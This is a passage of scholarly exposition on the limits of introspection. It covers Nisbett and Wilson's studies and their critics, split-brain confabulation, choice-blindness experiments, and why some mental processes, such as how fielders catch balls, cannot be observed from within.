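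Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested whether outsiders could say what had influenced a judgment as accurately as the people who had made it. They asked women to read a long file about someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. Versions of the file differed in whether they said she was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and had been in a serious car accident. Some readers also expected to meet her. The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then said how each of the five factors had affected each rating. Observers who had not read a file said how such factors would affect their own judgments.

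The table gives the correlations between the average reports and the actual effects of the factors. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Judgment | Readers' reports and observers' reports | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
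| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, and the observers were slightly more accurate about it, with a correlation of .98. On the other three judgments, the observers were about as inaccurate as the readers. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an outsider's. This kind of test can be called an observer comparison.

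The results are less decisive than they look because each correlation is calculated from only five pairs of averages, one for each factor. If the five factors are treated as a sample of those the researchers could have chosen, a correlation of .14 is compatible with a true value from about −.85 to .91. The agreement between readers and observers is more impressive because it was high for all four judgments.

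### Who was influenced by the word pair?

Showing that a particular person was wrong about an influence is harder than it looks. Suppose 100 people learn the pair "ocean–moon" and 20 of them later say "Tide". In a similar group who did not learn the pair, 10 out of 100 say it. If learning the pair never kept anyone from saying "Tide", then about 10 of the 20 said it because of the pair, and the rest would have said it anyway.

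Suppose one of the 20 is a woman who says "Tide" and explains that her mother uses it. Her mother may well use it whichever group the woman is in. To know her group, she would have to know what she would have said if she had not learned the pair. That never happened, so she can't remember it or discover it by attending to her own mind. Even if she noticed the ocean and the moon crossing her mind just before "Tide" did, the word might have come to her a moment later without them. The experimenters can't tell which group she is in either. They know that the pair made a difference to about 10 people only by comparing one crowd with another.

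So if all 20 deny that the pair influenced them, about 10 are wrong. If all 20 say that it did influence them, about 10 are still wrong. Nisbett and Wilson tried to measure people's awareness of the cues with a ratio:

awareness ratio = number who report an influence / estimated number influenced

If all 20 report an influence, the ratio is 20/10, or 200%. If seven do, it is 70%, whether the pair made the difference for all seven or for none of them. The ratio can therefore show that too many or too few people report an influence, but not whether the right people do. In the experiment, the ratios for the eight target words ranged from 0 to 244%. At 244%, about 24 people report an influence for every 10 who were influenced, so at least 14 of the 24 are probably wrong. These figures are also rather uncertain, because a rise from 10% to 20% would be only about eight people even if all 81 students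 had learned the cue, and some had not.

Given this, the second step of the argument still holds for the group, but not for any one person. If the pairs doubled the number of target answers and almost nobody mentioned them, some people must have left out something that made a difference. But a single denial is about as likely to be true as false. Those who mentioned their mother's detergent may still have given a true cause. Nisbett and Wilson accept that a stimulus in these studies may often have been necessary for the response but not sufficient, so that something else was the more important cause. For example, "ocean–moon" could hardly have made people think of "Tide" if they had never heard of the detergent.

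In *Self-reports on mental processes*, Nihm also questions whether researchers can conclude that people do not understand the causes of their behaviour from their failure to identify the one factor that an experimenter varied. Smith and Miller object that Nisbett and Wilson define causality in a way that denies people access to it. The word-pair case partly supports their objection, because the cause there is whatever makes the difference between two groups, and each person belongs to only one.

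*In Search of Introspection* (MacCoun, 1983) describes how several critics turned this into an objection to the design of the studies. They thought it unreasonable to expect people to notice the effect of something that never varied for them, when the researchers could detect it only by comparing groups. Nisbett and Lee Ross replied in 1980 that "life itself has a between design". People meet a warm teacher or a cold one, never the same teacher in both versions. If they saw both, they could work out the effect by watching their own ratings change, as an onlooker could. This is a good reply for everyday life. If people need a comparison to tell what influenced them, and life rarely offers one, they often won't know. But the reply doesn't settle whether they failed to observe something in their minds or had nothing there to observe.

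### Comparing people with outsiders

Smith and Miller also objected that Nisbett and Bellows had analysed group averages, which can hide what each person knows about herself. Suppose that spilled coffee makes half the readers like an applicant two points more and the other half like her two points less, and that every reader reports this correctly. The average effect and the average report are both zero, so the averages would not show that everyone was right. Smith and Miller obtained the original data, compared each woman's ratings with her own reports, and found small but statistically significant correlations. Women who said that a factor had influenced them tended to give above-average ratings where that factor was concerned.

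Smith and Miller took this as clear evidence that people have access to their mental processes. It shows that the averages had hidden something, but the women could have known what influenced their judgments without observing themselves making them. Nisbett and Wilson had already conceded that people may know about their own unusual reactions. Someone who has learned over the years that she can't stand clumsy people will report the influence of spilled coffee more accurately than a stranger would. Someone who remembers giving a low rating and works out why will also be more accurate than a stranger.

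Later researchers tried to separate these possibilities. Peter Wright and Peter Rip, whose work MacCoun also describes, asked 140 high-school students and their parents to rank 32 imaginary colleges, then asked each person what had mattered in their own rankings and in those of the rest of the family. People identified what had mattered in their own rankings more accurately than their relatives did. Robert Kraut and Steven Lewis warned people in advance that they would have to explain their judgments, and found a correlation of .42 between what people said had influenced them and what actually had. When they statistically controlled for what untrained observers would have expected, the correlation fell to .15, which was still reliable. So an outsider could have identified most of what these people got right, but perhaps not quite all of it.

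Adair and Spinner, in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), argue that agreement between participants and outsiders is also confounded as evidence. If a question hints at the answer the experimenter expects, both groups get the hint, and they will agree whether or not the participants can introspect. They would also agree if the participants introspected accurately and the observers had a correct theory. This matters most for the judgment of intelligence, where the observers scored .98. The readers had almost no room to do better, so the agreement can't show whether they were observing themselves. When both groups make the same mistake, as they did about bystanders, it is much harder to believe that the participants had observed what really happened. The evidence is therefore strongest where people are wrong, and it does not establish that they rely on causal theories even when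 they are right.

In *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, Beauvois and Cambon (1997) provide some of the missing support. They repeated part of the experiment with 96 business students and varied three of the facts about the applicant: her academic record, the spilled coffee and the car accident. They told half of the students to form an overall impression of her and the other half to memorise as many details as possible. As in the original study, the students who formed an impression were poor at saying what had influenced them. The correlation between reported and actual effects was only .25 for these students, compared with .97 for those who memorised the details.

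The most likely explanation for the memorisers' accurate reports is that everyone had the same causal theories, and that the memorisers, who had not formed an opinion along the way, used those theories to make their judgments at the end. Their reports would then be almost perfectly accurate without any introspection. Beauvois and Cambon also considered whether the memorisers introspected better because they still had the facts in mind. But they noticed that the two groups gave very similar reports (.85) even though the actual effects in the two groups were unrelated (−.02). The impression group's reports about their own judgments also described the memorisers' judgments well (.85). These correlations are based on averages, twelve for each group, so a small amount of individual self-knowledge could have gone unnoticed.

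### Did the question come too late?

A mental process that lasts a second or two may be partly forgotten before anyone asks about it. According to the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, people can report what is in short-term memory while they are working on a task, but afterwards they can report only what they have stored. In 1980 they argued that Nisbett and Wilson had relied entirely on questions asked afterwards, most of them poorly designed. Someone asked "Why do you suppose you did?" may not realise that he is supposed to search his memory, and may find it easier to make up a reasonable answer.

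Nisbett and Wilson had asked most of their questions within minutes of the mental process they were asking about, and often within seconds. They admitted that this did not prove people could never report accurately on such processes. Proving that would require interrupting a process while it was happening, or training people in advance to watch for it.

In 1980 Peter White showed people 32 short descriptions of fictitious individuals and asked how much they would like each one. One group reported immediately after each judgment how much each piece of information had affected it. The other group reported this a week later, when they had presumably forgotten how they made their judgments and could only rely on general beliefs. The immediate reports were more accurate for three of the traits, though the difference disappeared when White averaged across people as Nisbett and Bellows had. The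 greater accuracy of the immediate reports seemed to be good evidence that people briefly remember something of the process, but *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reanalyzed White's data and found no evidence that such memory had made people more accurate.

MacCoun ran a similar experiment with 146 students and 32 descriptions. Some students thought aloud as they made their judgments, some were told to pay attention to how they made them, and some had no special instructions. Some gave their reports immediately and others a week later. He also recruited observers, who each saw one student's ratings and, in the think-aloud condition, heard the recording. The reports were more accurate than chance, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between conditions or between students and observers. With 5 to 11 students in each group, he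 could easily have missed a modest difference.

Very long delays probably do matter. In another study that MacCoun describes, women recorded their mood every day for two months, along with things that might affect it, such as the weather and the day of the week. At the end, the women's beliefs about what had affected their mood differed greatly from what their records showed, and were almost the same as observers' beliefs. Nobody could remember how her mood had come about on each of sixty days, so this result is weak evidence about what she might have noticed at the time.

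The experiments on delay do not settle the matter. Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, write that the whole empirical debate soon came to a standstill, with "multiple layers of inconclusiveness" that White had summarised in 1988. They tried to avoid this problem by studying choice blindness, in which people explain choices they did not make.

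### Causes and processes

*Telling More Than We Can Know* is about whether people can observe mental processes, but the studies mostly asked people about causes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that sceptics have confused the two. The position of the stockings was a cause of the shopper's decision, not a step in it. She might have been aware of comparing the pairs, hesitating and making up her mind, and still not have known that their position affected the result. The article also argues that researchers have mistaken other ways of answering, such as reasoning and looking back, for introspection. If the shopper answered by working out what makes one pair of stockings better than another, her reasoning was wrong, but she may not have introspected, so her mistake doesn't show that introspection misled her.

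Nisbett and Wilson could accept much of the second point, since they themselves say that people in these studies probably did not even try to consult their memories. The first is more damaging. When Nisbett and Ross restated the question in 1980, they asked whether a person knows that certain responses depend on certain stimuli, which is a question about causes. Nisbett and Wilson could reply that if the shopper had been able to observe her whole decision, she would have seen position affecting it. But this is true only if the effect was visible in the process. She may have looked at the last pair a little longer, noticed that she was doing so, and not known that it mattered.

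The argument also needs a clear distinction between processes, which people supposedly can't observe, and contents, which they can. Nisbett and Wilson allow that people know their own sensations, plans and emotions far better than outsiders do. They describe an acquaintance who claimed to know exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. They reply that this was only an intermediate result, and that he still didn't know how he had come up with his uncle's name. But any report of a step could be dismissed in this way. Smith and Miller object that an accurate report will always count as a report of content, and an inaccurate one as a failure to report a process, so no result could prove the theory wrong. White adds that every process can be divided into smaller ones.

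The observer comparison gives Nisbett and Wilson a partial answer, because the test doesn't depend on whether something counts as a content or a process. If people regularly described the influences on their judgments better than well-informed outsiders could, and the advantage did not come from knowing their own habits or watching their own behaviour, that would be strong evidence against the theory. Kraut and Lewis's .15 may be a small sign of such an advantage. But if someone does no better than an outsider, the test doesn't show that they observed none of the process. The acquaintance who thought of his uncle did know one step in how the name came to him.

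## False explanations of one's own choices

In the word-pair experiment, researchers could show that some people had overlooked a real influence, but not which people. To show that a particular person's explanation is false, a researcher must know what caused the choice, or at least that the stated reason cannot be the cause. Two kinds of experiment come close to this. In one, patients explain their actions after surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of their brain. In the other, healthy people explain a choice they did not make.

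### What counts as confabulation

Confabulation is a sincere explanation of one's own behaviour or state that is false or has no proper basis. Neurologists first used the word for patients with severe memory loss who describe events that never happened. A man who has been in hospital for a month may say he spent yesterday at the office, and believe it. Psychologists later applied the word to healthy people who explain their own choices.

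Suppose a woman turns down a job and says the commute was too long. If she knows the real reason was the salary, she is lying. If she did turn it down because of the commute, but had misread the timetable, she has made an ordinary error about the commute, though she is right about her reason. If she turned it down because the interviewer reminded her of a teacher she hated, but she sincerely believes it was the commute, she is confabulating.

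In a less obvious case, the journey really was her reason, but she says so only because long journeys generally put people off. If she says "I suppose it was the journey", she has guessed correctly. If she thinks she is remembering her reason, her answer counts as confabulation under the definition above, because it has no proper basis even though it is true. Researchers can hardly ever identify such cases, because they look just like accurate reports.

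Before calling a report confabulated, a researcher therefore has to show four things:

1. The person believes the explanation.
2. The person offers it as knowledge of their own reasons, not as a guess.
3. The explanation is false, or the person had no access to whatever would make it true.
4. The explanation is about the choice in question. Someone who is asked "why did you choose this one?" may instead say what they like about it now.

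### The chicken and the snow shovel

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the band of nerve fibres that joins the two hemispheres of the brain. In the early 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues began to test people who had had this operation. If a patient stares at a dot on a screen, a picture that appears briefly on one side of the dot reaches only the opposite hemisphere. Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left hemisphere controls speech.

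Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux describe the best-known test in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). Their patient was a teenage boy known as P.S.

1. They flashed a picture of a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a picture of a snowy scene to his right hemisphere.
2. They then showed him a set of other pictures, which he could look at freely, and asked him to point to the ones that went with what he had seen.
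3. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel.
4. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

He was right about the chicken, but his left hand almost certainly pointed to the shovel because of the snow, and the hemisphere that controlled his speech had received no picture of snow. He could have said he didn't know why he had picked the shovel. In other tests, the researchers flashed written commands to his right hemisphere, which, unusually, could understand a lot of language. When the command was to laugh, he laughed, and explained that the researchers had a funny way of making a living.

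These cases meet the conditions for confabulation unusually well. The experimenters knew the cause because they had supplied it, and they had good reason to think the information never reached the part of the brain that produced the explanation. P.S. answered promptly and did not seem to be guessing. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a system that constructs explanations for whatever the person does, and that healthy people have one too. The claim about healthy people needs more evidence. P.S.'s case shows that a person can fill a gap in their information without noticing the gap, but surgery created his, so the case does not show how often healthy people have such gaps.

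Some researchers also concluded from these patients that cutting the corpus callosum leaves two minds in one head. When only P.S.'s right hemisphere had received the key word of a question, he could spell out an answer in letter tiles with his left hand. When Gazzaniga and LeDoux asked what job he wanted, he said he would be a draughtsman, but he spelled out "automobile race" with his left hand.

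In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut in surgery. The patients could indicate whether a shape had appeared, and roughly where, anywhere in their visual field, using either hand or words. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each patient had two separate minds, because they should then have been able to report shapes on the left only with the left hand. The patients also could not tell whether two shapes on opposite sides of their visual field were the same. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves a single conscious person. Lukas Volz, Gazzaniga and others replied that one hemisphere may be able to pass simple signals to the other through small body movements, and that each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side.

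This dispute matters more for the number of minds than for confabulation. The signals that Volz and Gazzaniga describe could convey that something was on the left, but probably not that it was a snowy scene, and Pinto's patients could not compare pictures on opposite sides of the dot either. So P.S. probably lacked the information he needed, whether he was one person with a gap in what he could report or two minds, one explaining what the other had done.

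### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues used a card trick to create a similar situation in healthy people (*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, 2005). An experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down and slid one across the table. The participant picked it up and explained why they had chosen it. Each participant made 15 choices, and on three of them the experimenter used a hidden duplicate to hand over the rejected face.

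Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including those they identified in interviews afterwards, the total was no more than 26%. It made no difference whether the two faces were fairly similar or quite different. People noticed more swaps when they could look at the faces for as long as they liked, but even then, with the less similar faces, they noticed no more than 27% at the time. Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness.

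Raters scored the reasons people gave for swapped faces and for faces they had chosen, without knowing which were which. They found no difference in how emotional, specific or certain the reasons were. The reasons were also about equally long. After a swap, people were no more likely to laugh or to have nothing to say. They questioned their own motives more often, but only in 5% of the reports.

Some of the reasons participants gave for swapped faces must be false, because they mention something that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when the participant had chosen a blonde. The experiment can therefore show that a particular person's explanation is wrong. Other reasons must have come from the original choice. A participant might say she liked the woman's smile while holding a photograph of someone solemn. So at least some of the people who missed the swap had kept a trace of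 their real reason.

The reasons people give for real and swapped choices look so alike that Johansson and colleagues raise the more radical possibility that people also confabulate when they explain their real choices. The similarity doesn't show this, because an honest witness and a good liar may sound the same, although only the witness is remembering. The reasons were also very short, averaging 33 characters for real choices and 38 for swapped ones. If someone says only that a woman has a nice face, a rater has little chance of telling which face they chose.

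The fourth condition for confabulation is also a problem here. A man handed the wrong photograph may look at it again and decide that he likes it. If he then says "I like her dark hair", this may be true of his present taste. It is a false explanation only if he means that dark hair was the reason for his original choice.

### Did people notice and say nothing?

Participants who saw the swap but were too polite to mention it would not believe their own explanations, so they would fail the first condition. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that the interviews afterwards had ruled out such politeness, and many participants were visibly surprised when they learned about the trick.

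*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) challenges this with two experiments. In the first, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and a computer showed them the wrong picture on 8 of 30 trials. They pointed out about 56% of the swaps. Afterwards the researchers explained the trick, showed the participants all the pairs and asked which ones had been swapped. The participants correctly picked out 115 of the 138 swaps they had let pass. Their pupils had also widened more after a swap than after an ordinary trial, whether or not they said anything, which suggests surprise. Ten people had never mentioned a swap, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten admitted that they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them, so they were playing along rather than confabulating.

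The second experiment, with 23 people, used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, as Johansson and colleagues had. Participants later picked out only 20 of the 68 swaps they had let pass (29%). They also wrongly picked out about 9% of the unchanged pairs, which suggests they remembered something, but much less than with the colour photographs. Their pupils widened even after swaps they neither mentioned nor remembered. The researchers think people often noticed these swaps too, but pupils can perhaps respond to a mismatch that the person never becomes aware of. It is also easier to keep quiet about a wrong picture on a screen, where one may have pressed the wrong key, than after pointing at a photograph on a table.

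The size of the effect depends on the task. *This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014) found that when people made an evaluative choice between faces, they missed only 27% of swaps at the time. In another kind of decision about faces, they missed about a third if they saw the wrong face immediately, but 68% if they saw it 48 hours later. People seem to miss a swap mainly when they remember the original poorly, and unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. Choice blindness is probably real, but we can infer little from the original figures about how often people would fail to notice being given the wrong thing in ordinary life.

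### A guided interview

If people give false reasons because they never try to recall their choice, helping them recall it should change the result. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) tested this in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings* by repeating the card experiment with 30 students. In three trials, the experimenter swapped the photograph each student had chosen. In two of these, the experimenter asked the usual question of why the student had chosen this face. In the other, the student received the photograph face down, and the experimenter interviewed them about the choice for 17 to 45 minutes before they turned it over.

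The interviewer asked students to go back to the moment when they first saw the two faces, then asked what they had looked at first, what happened next and how they knew they had decided. She never asked "why", because that question invites people to justify themselves. She could ask "when you look at her eyes, do you see only the eyes?" only if the student had already mentioned eyes. Students gave much more detailed answers than usual. Some said they had mentally laid one face over the other to compare the features. Others said they had imagined greeting each woman and noticed how they felt.

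| Swaps noticed | After the interview | After the usual question |
|---|---|---|
| When the student saw the photograph | 8 of 25 (32%) | 5 of 48 (10%) |
| At any point, including afterwards | 20 of 25 (80%) | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people can access their decision processes if they perform the right mental acts. The students noticed more swaps after an interview even though far more time had passed since they saw the face, so they had not simply forgotten it. They had spent no longer on the choices that led to an interview than on the others, and could not have known that an interview was coming.

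But the interview may have made them suspicious. Someone who has answered questions about a single photograph for half an hour will probably look at it carefully when she turns it over. Suspicion does seem to matter. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* reports three experiments in which people were more likely to point out a swap when the experimenter seemed unreliable. The interviewer in Petitmengin's experiment also knew which photographs were the wrong ones. Petitmengin and colleagues reply that the same person did both jobs in the original experiment, and that the transcripts show no hints about the faces. They add that an interviewer who wanted the student to notice the swap could only have helped her remember her choice, which was the purpose of the interview. This answers the worry about hints, but a long interview could still make the student think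 something about the photograph matters.

The 80% figure is problematic because 12 of the 20 students who noticed the swap after an interview did not report it when they turned the photograph over. They identified it only at the end, in some cases after the experimenter had explained the trick. By then, the interviewed choice stood out from the others. Petitmengin and colleagues quote one student as saying, "This was when you asked me a lot of questions". As they describe the design, the interview always followed a swap, so we cannot tell how many students would have claimed a swap after a long interview about the face they really had chosen. The difference between 32% and 10% is better evidence, though it comes from only 13 cases.

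Even if the interview improved the students' memory, it may not have shown them how they decided. A student who remembers which face she chose can notice that she is holding the wrong one without knowing why she preferred the other. The descriptions of tracing and saying hello may well be accurate, and an outsider could not have guessed such details. But the experiment tested whether students remembered which face they chose, not whether they had compared the faces in the way they said.

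### Why a false explanation does not feel false

When P.S. explained the shovel, he had no sense that anything was missing. He could see a shovel, he knew he had seen a claw, and chicken sheds do need cleaning. Everything he could check agreed with his explanation. Only the picture of snow could have contradicted it, and he could not report that.

A participant who misses a swap is in a similar position. She is holding a photograph of a woman with dark hair, she finds dark hair attractive, and in ordinary life people who point to a photograph nearly always receive that photograph. If she relies, as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do, on what generally makes people choose one thing over another, she will find her explanation convincing because it fits, just as a true one would. To notice the mistake, she would have to recall the original face, and she has no reason to try. People's confidence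 is therefore a poor guide to whether they are right. Johansson and colleagues described the experiment to people who had missed every swap, without telling them that they had just taken part in it, and 84% said they would have noticed.

The psychologist Emily Pronin has studied a related mistake, which she calls the introspection illusion. People treat introspection as good evidence about their own motives, but they judge other people by their behavior. For example, a manager who has promoted only men might wonder whether he is biased, search his mind for hostile thoughts about women, find none and decide that he is fair. A colleague would judge him by his promotions. If the bias works through a process he can't observe, he would find no hostile thoughts whether or not he was biased, so their absence is very weak evidence that he is fair.

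In 2007, Pronin and Matthew Kugler tested whether people judge others by their behaviour only because they can't read anyone else's mind. They let observers know what the people they were judging had been thinking. The observers still gave those thoughts less weight than people gave their own, and people still saw themselves as less biased than others. They stopped seeing themselves this way only after reading about how unconscious processes affect judgment. This suggests that people had relied on introspection when they judged themselves less biased, though they may have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. It does not show that each of them was as biased as everyone else.

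### How much access people think they have

Psychologists have often assumed that people believe their own minds to be completely open to them. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued in 2008 that this belief is probably universal and innate. Kozuch and Nichols (2011), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, ran five surveys, mostly of American undergraduates, to test whether people believe this.

In the first, students read about people who were paying close attention to their own thoughts but did not know something about them. John, for example, is deciding to go outside, but does not know *that* he is deciding this, or does not know *why*. The students rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that this could really happen. On average, they were undecided about whether someone could fail to know that he was in a mental state (4.1), but tended to agree that he could fail to know why (5.3). So they did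 not assume that people know everything about their own mental states.

In the second survey, students agreed that they could usually see what led them to a decision if they paid attention (5.5), and agreed less strongly about an urge (4.7). The third survey described two experiments that Nisbett and Wilson had discussed and asked whether the participants would have known what was affecting them. Students correctly expected people not to realise that "ocean–moon" had made them think of Tide (3.2). But they expected the volunteers who took more electric shocks to know that they had blamed a pill for their symptoms (5.2), though few had said so. About half of the students in this survey were excluded because they could not explain the experiment they had read about.

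Kozuch and Nichols suspected that people expect to be aware of an influence when it would be a sensible reason for acting. In the fourth survey, people read that players in a game gave away more money when there was either a webcam or a drawing of an eye on their computer. It makes sense to be more generous if someone may be watching, but not because of a drawing. When asked whether the players knew they had been affected, people gave an average rating of 3.9 for the webcam and 2.7 for the drawing, on a scale from 1 to 6. The webcam rating was only just above the middle of the scale, so people were hardly sure that the players would know.

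In the last survey, 68% of students thought that if they decided to flex their wrist, they would know they had decided by the time activity began in the part of the brain that moves the body. Only 19% thought the same about flinching from a picture of a spider.

Kozuch and Nichols explain this overconfidence as an illusion of explanatory depth, without supposing that it is innate. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil gave the illusion its name in 2002, when they found that people think they understand how a zip or a flush toilet works until they try to explain it in detail, and then rate their understanding lower. The illusion hardly affected people's ratings of how well they knew the plot of a film or how to bake biscuits. It seems to be strongest for things with a few obvious parts, because people who can see the parts think they know how they work together. A decision also seems to have obvious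 parts, such as a wish, a thought about how to satisfy it and an intention. People can name these and rarely find out that they have left anything out. Kozuch and Nichols did not test this directly, which they could have done by asking people to explain one of their own decisions step by step and then rate again how well they understood it.

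## Why some mental processes cannot be observed from within

Nisbett and Wilson collected evidence that people do not observe the processes behind their judgments, but they mostly left open why. Philosophers and scientists have proposed at least seven reasons, and more than one may apply to the same process. The reasons differ in what a person could do about them. Asking people sooner should help if they cannot report a step in their thinking because they forget it within seconds, but it will make no difference if the step takes place in a system that never passes it on to the parts of the brain that produce speech.

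### Systems that pass on only their results

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that perception and the understanding of speech depend on specialised systems, which he called modules. Each module deals with one kind of input, works fast and cannot be switched off at will. It also uses little information from the rest of the mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, so her knowledge does not reach the module. Fodor thought that the rest of the mind receives a module's result, such as the apparent length of a line, but has hardly any access to the steps that led to it.

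In some vision experiments, researchers show people two vertical lines, one above the other and slightly out of line, for 30 milliseconds, then the same figure with the offset reversed for another 30 milliseconds. People see a single figure and no movement. But *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli* reports that a magnetic pulse to the brain as late as 360 milliseconds after the first figure appears can make what people see more like one of the two figures, depending on the pulse's timing. The visual system must therefore still have some separate trace of each figure at that point, although the person only ever sees one.

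Fodor did not think general reasoning was modular, because almost anything a person knows may bear on what she should believe. His modules may explain why a shopper can't say how she recognises a stocking, but not why she doesn't know that its position affected her choice. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 and Dehaene and Changeux later developed, covers more cases. In this theory, many specialised systems work in parallel outside consciousness, and something becomes conscious when it is available to all of them at once, including those for memory, planning and speech. The shopper's impression that one pair is better might become available in this way, while the process that favoured the last pair she looked at does not.

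The theory specifies where the hidden steps are, but it is less clear why their results become widely available to other mental systems while the steps do not. Perhaps the other systems rarely have any use for the steps. Training can also move the boundary between what people can and cannot observe in their own minds. An art student can learn to notice that a distant house takes up less of her view than her thumb, though she normally just sees a house of ordinary size. Some philosophers draw the boundary much more tightly. Carruthers, for example, argues that people have no special access even to their own beliefs and desires.

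Researchers may also have overestimated how much the brain does unconsciously. *Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging* criticises a common argument. Researchers find that people cannot consciously tell two stimuli apart significantly better than chance, but that their brain activity does differ significantly, and conclude that the brain has information the person lacks. But if people guess correctly 53% of the time and a computer guesses correctly from their brain activity 55% of the time, one result may be statistically significant and the other not, even though they hardly differ. To show that the brain has more information, researchers would have to compare the two measures directly. The earlier result with the two figures doesn't depend on such a comparison, because the pulse changes what people see.

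### How a fielder catches a ball

Someone who runs to catch a ball can rarely say how she knew which way to run. Psychologists have filmed people doing this and found that, at least when the ball is coming straight towards her, the catcher relies on her angle of gaze. This is how far above the horizontal she has to look to see the ball.

Suppose a ball leaves the thrower's hand at her eye level and will reach her eyes after *T* seconds. Its horizontal speed is *v*, gravity is *g*, and there is no air resistance.

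1. After *t* seconds, the ball's height above her eyes is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*).
2. Its horizontal distance from her is *v*(*T* − *t*).
3. The tangent of her angle of gaze is the height divided by the distance, which is *gt*/2*v*.

The tangent therefore increases at a constant rate until the ball arrives, so the angle rises more and more slowly. For a ball thrown at 45 degrees, the angle is about 14 degrees after a quarter of the flight, 27 after half, 37 after three quarters and 45 at the end. The ball starts to fall halfway through, but her gaze keeps rising because the ball is also getting closer.

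If the ball is going to land in front of a fielder, her gaze will start to fall before it arrives. If it is going over her head, her gaze will rise faster and faster. Air resistance changes the numbers but not these patterns. Fielders seem to run at whatever speed keeps the angle of their gaze rising at a decreasing rate. A fielder running forwards speeds up if her gaze starts to drop, and slows down if it starts to rise faster. She reaches the right place at the same time as the ball, without working out in advance where that place is.

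Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, tested whether people know that they use their angle of gaze to catch a ball. They asked 18 people who considered themselves better than average at ball games how they would decide whether to move. Only one mentioned the angle of gaze. He was a physics graduate student trying to work out the answer from first principles, and he was wrong about how the angle was used. Some of the others credited "experience". The rest said they judged by the highest point of the ball's flight, and would run forward if it was closer to the thrower than to them. But fielders start running before the ball reaches its highest point, and they cannot see from their position when it gets there. People may have been imagining the throw from the side, where the highest point is obvious.

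In a second experiment, the researchers explained what the angle of gaze was and asked 24 students how it would change during five kinds of throw. Students were good at describing a ball that fell short or went overhead, but for a ball caught in front of the eyes, their average accuracy was only 28%, with half marks for partly correct answers. Most thought their gaze would go up and then down. They were as confident about this answer as about the others, and skilled players did no better than people who hardly played.

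The students' accurate answers may not have come from experience either. Anyone who assumes that her gaze rises and falls with the ball will be right about a ball that falls short. She will also realise that she must look almost straight up at a ball passing overhead. The assumption fails for a ball coming to her eyes, which is the case the students got wrong. As in Nisbett and Wilson's studies, a plausible theory can produce both the correct answers and the mistakes.

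Reed and colleagues then asked nine students to catch balls while concentrating on their angle of gaze, and to choose from seven descriptions of how it had changed immediately after each throw. They filmed the throws to check the students' answers. In each student's catch closest to eye level, they found that the student's gaze had risen throughout, at a decreasing rate. Only one student chose that description. Six said that their gaze had gone up and then stayed constant, and two said that it had dropped dramatically at the last moment.

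The six were not far wrong, since the angle changes slowly near the end. Reed and colleagues reply that people in an earlier experiment had controlled their running by changes at even steeper angles, so these changes should have been large enough to detect. The earlier experiment shows that the visual system can use the information, but the students may still have been unable to notice it. The two who reported a drop are harder to explain this way. They seem to have trusted what had just happened less than the theory that their gaze must follow the ball down.

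### Knowledge that nobody has put into words

A fielder may be unable to report the rule she follows to catch a ball because it isn't stored explicitly anywhere in her mind. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and he called such knowledge tacit. For example, a woman can pick out a friend's face from a thousand others but can't say how.

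A simulation shows how a system can follow a rule without containing a statement of it. Peter McLeod and a colleague built an artificial neural network, a set of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Its input was the changing angle of gaze, and its output was how fast to speed up or slow down. They made variants of the network, kept those that got closest to the ball and combined them to produce the next generation. After about 50 generations, a network reached the ball on time by keeping the angle rising at a decreasing rate. They had not given it this rule, and no single connection encoded it. Reed and colleagues think that the strengths of connections in a fielder's brain hold the rule in a similar way. She can't report the rule because reporting it takes concepts, and the connections contain none.

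In 1978 the philosopher Stephen Stich gave the name "subdoxastic" to mental states that help produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. Suppose a speaker's brain stores a rule of grammar, and she also believes that if this rule is correct, Noam Chomsky is badly mistaken. If she believed the rule, she could conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But she does not draw that conclusion, because the stored rule only helps her understand sentences and she cannot use it to reason about linguists. On Stich's view, such a state is cut off from most of her other thoughts as well as from introspection.

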